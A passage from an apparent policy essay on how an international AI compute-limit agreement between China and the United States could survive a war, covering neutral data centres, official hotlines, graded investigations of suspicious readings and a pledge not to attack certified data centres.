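The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. A state could have sensitive calculations checked there without letting foreign officials into its own facilities. But during a war, it might refuse to send even encrypted samples of secret work abroad. The approach would be more realistic for commercial data centres than for military ones.

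Officials would also need to talk when something looked wrong. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo compares this with the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact although their governments distrusted each other. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials calling one another regularly about AI. But the Americans and Soviets were fighting a common enemy, so the comparison fits much less well if China and the United States are at war with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did set up a direct line as rivals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But either side can refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023, when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

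Officials who did talk would need agreed steps between making a phone call and destroying data centres. The critic of Plan A complains that the plan has no such procedure and leaves the two leaders to bargain and threaten. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation. To handle suspicious readings, Cankaya recommends that the parties test the equipment for false alarms and agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that end by finding either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. Neutral inspectors could carry out the first few steps within days, before either government had publicly committed itself.

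The most ambitious form of reassurance would be to keep the AI agreement separate from the war. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including after the Kargil war of 1999. Their treaty on sharing the Indus rivers survived three wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Separation can therefore last for decades and still fail in a later crisis.

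A compute agreement could include a similar promise not to attack any data centre that neutral inspectors had certified as complying. That would give a government at war a reason to keep the limit, because a site that broke it would lose its protection. Neither side would spare a data centre used to choose targets for air strikes, so military AI would have to run elsewhere. Harack and colleagues already recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The promise would be easy to make in peacetime, and a government that later wanted to keep the limit could cite the protection of its data centres as a reason.
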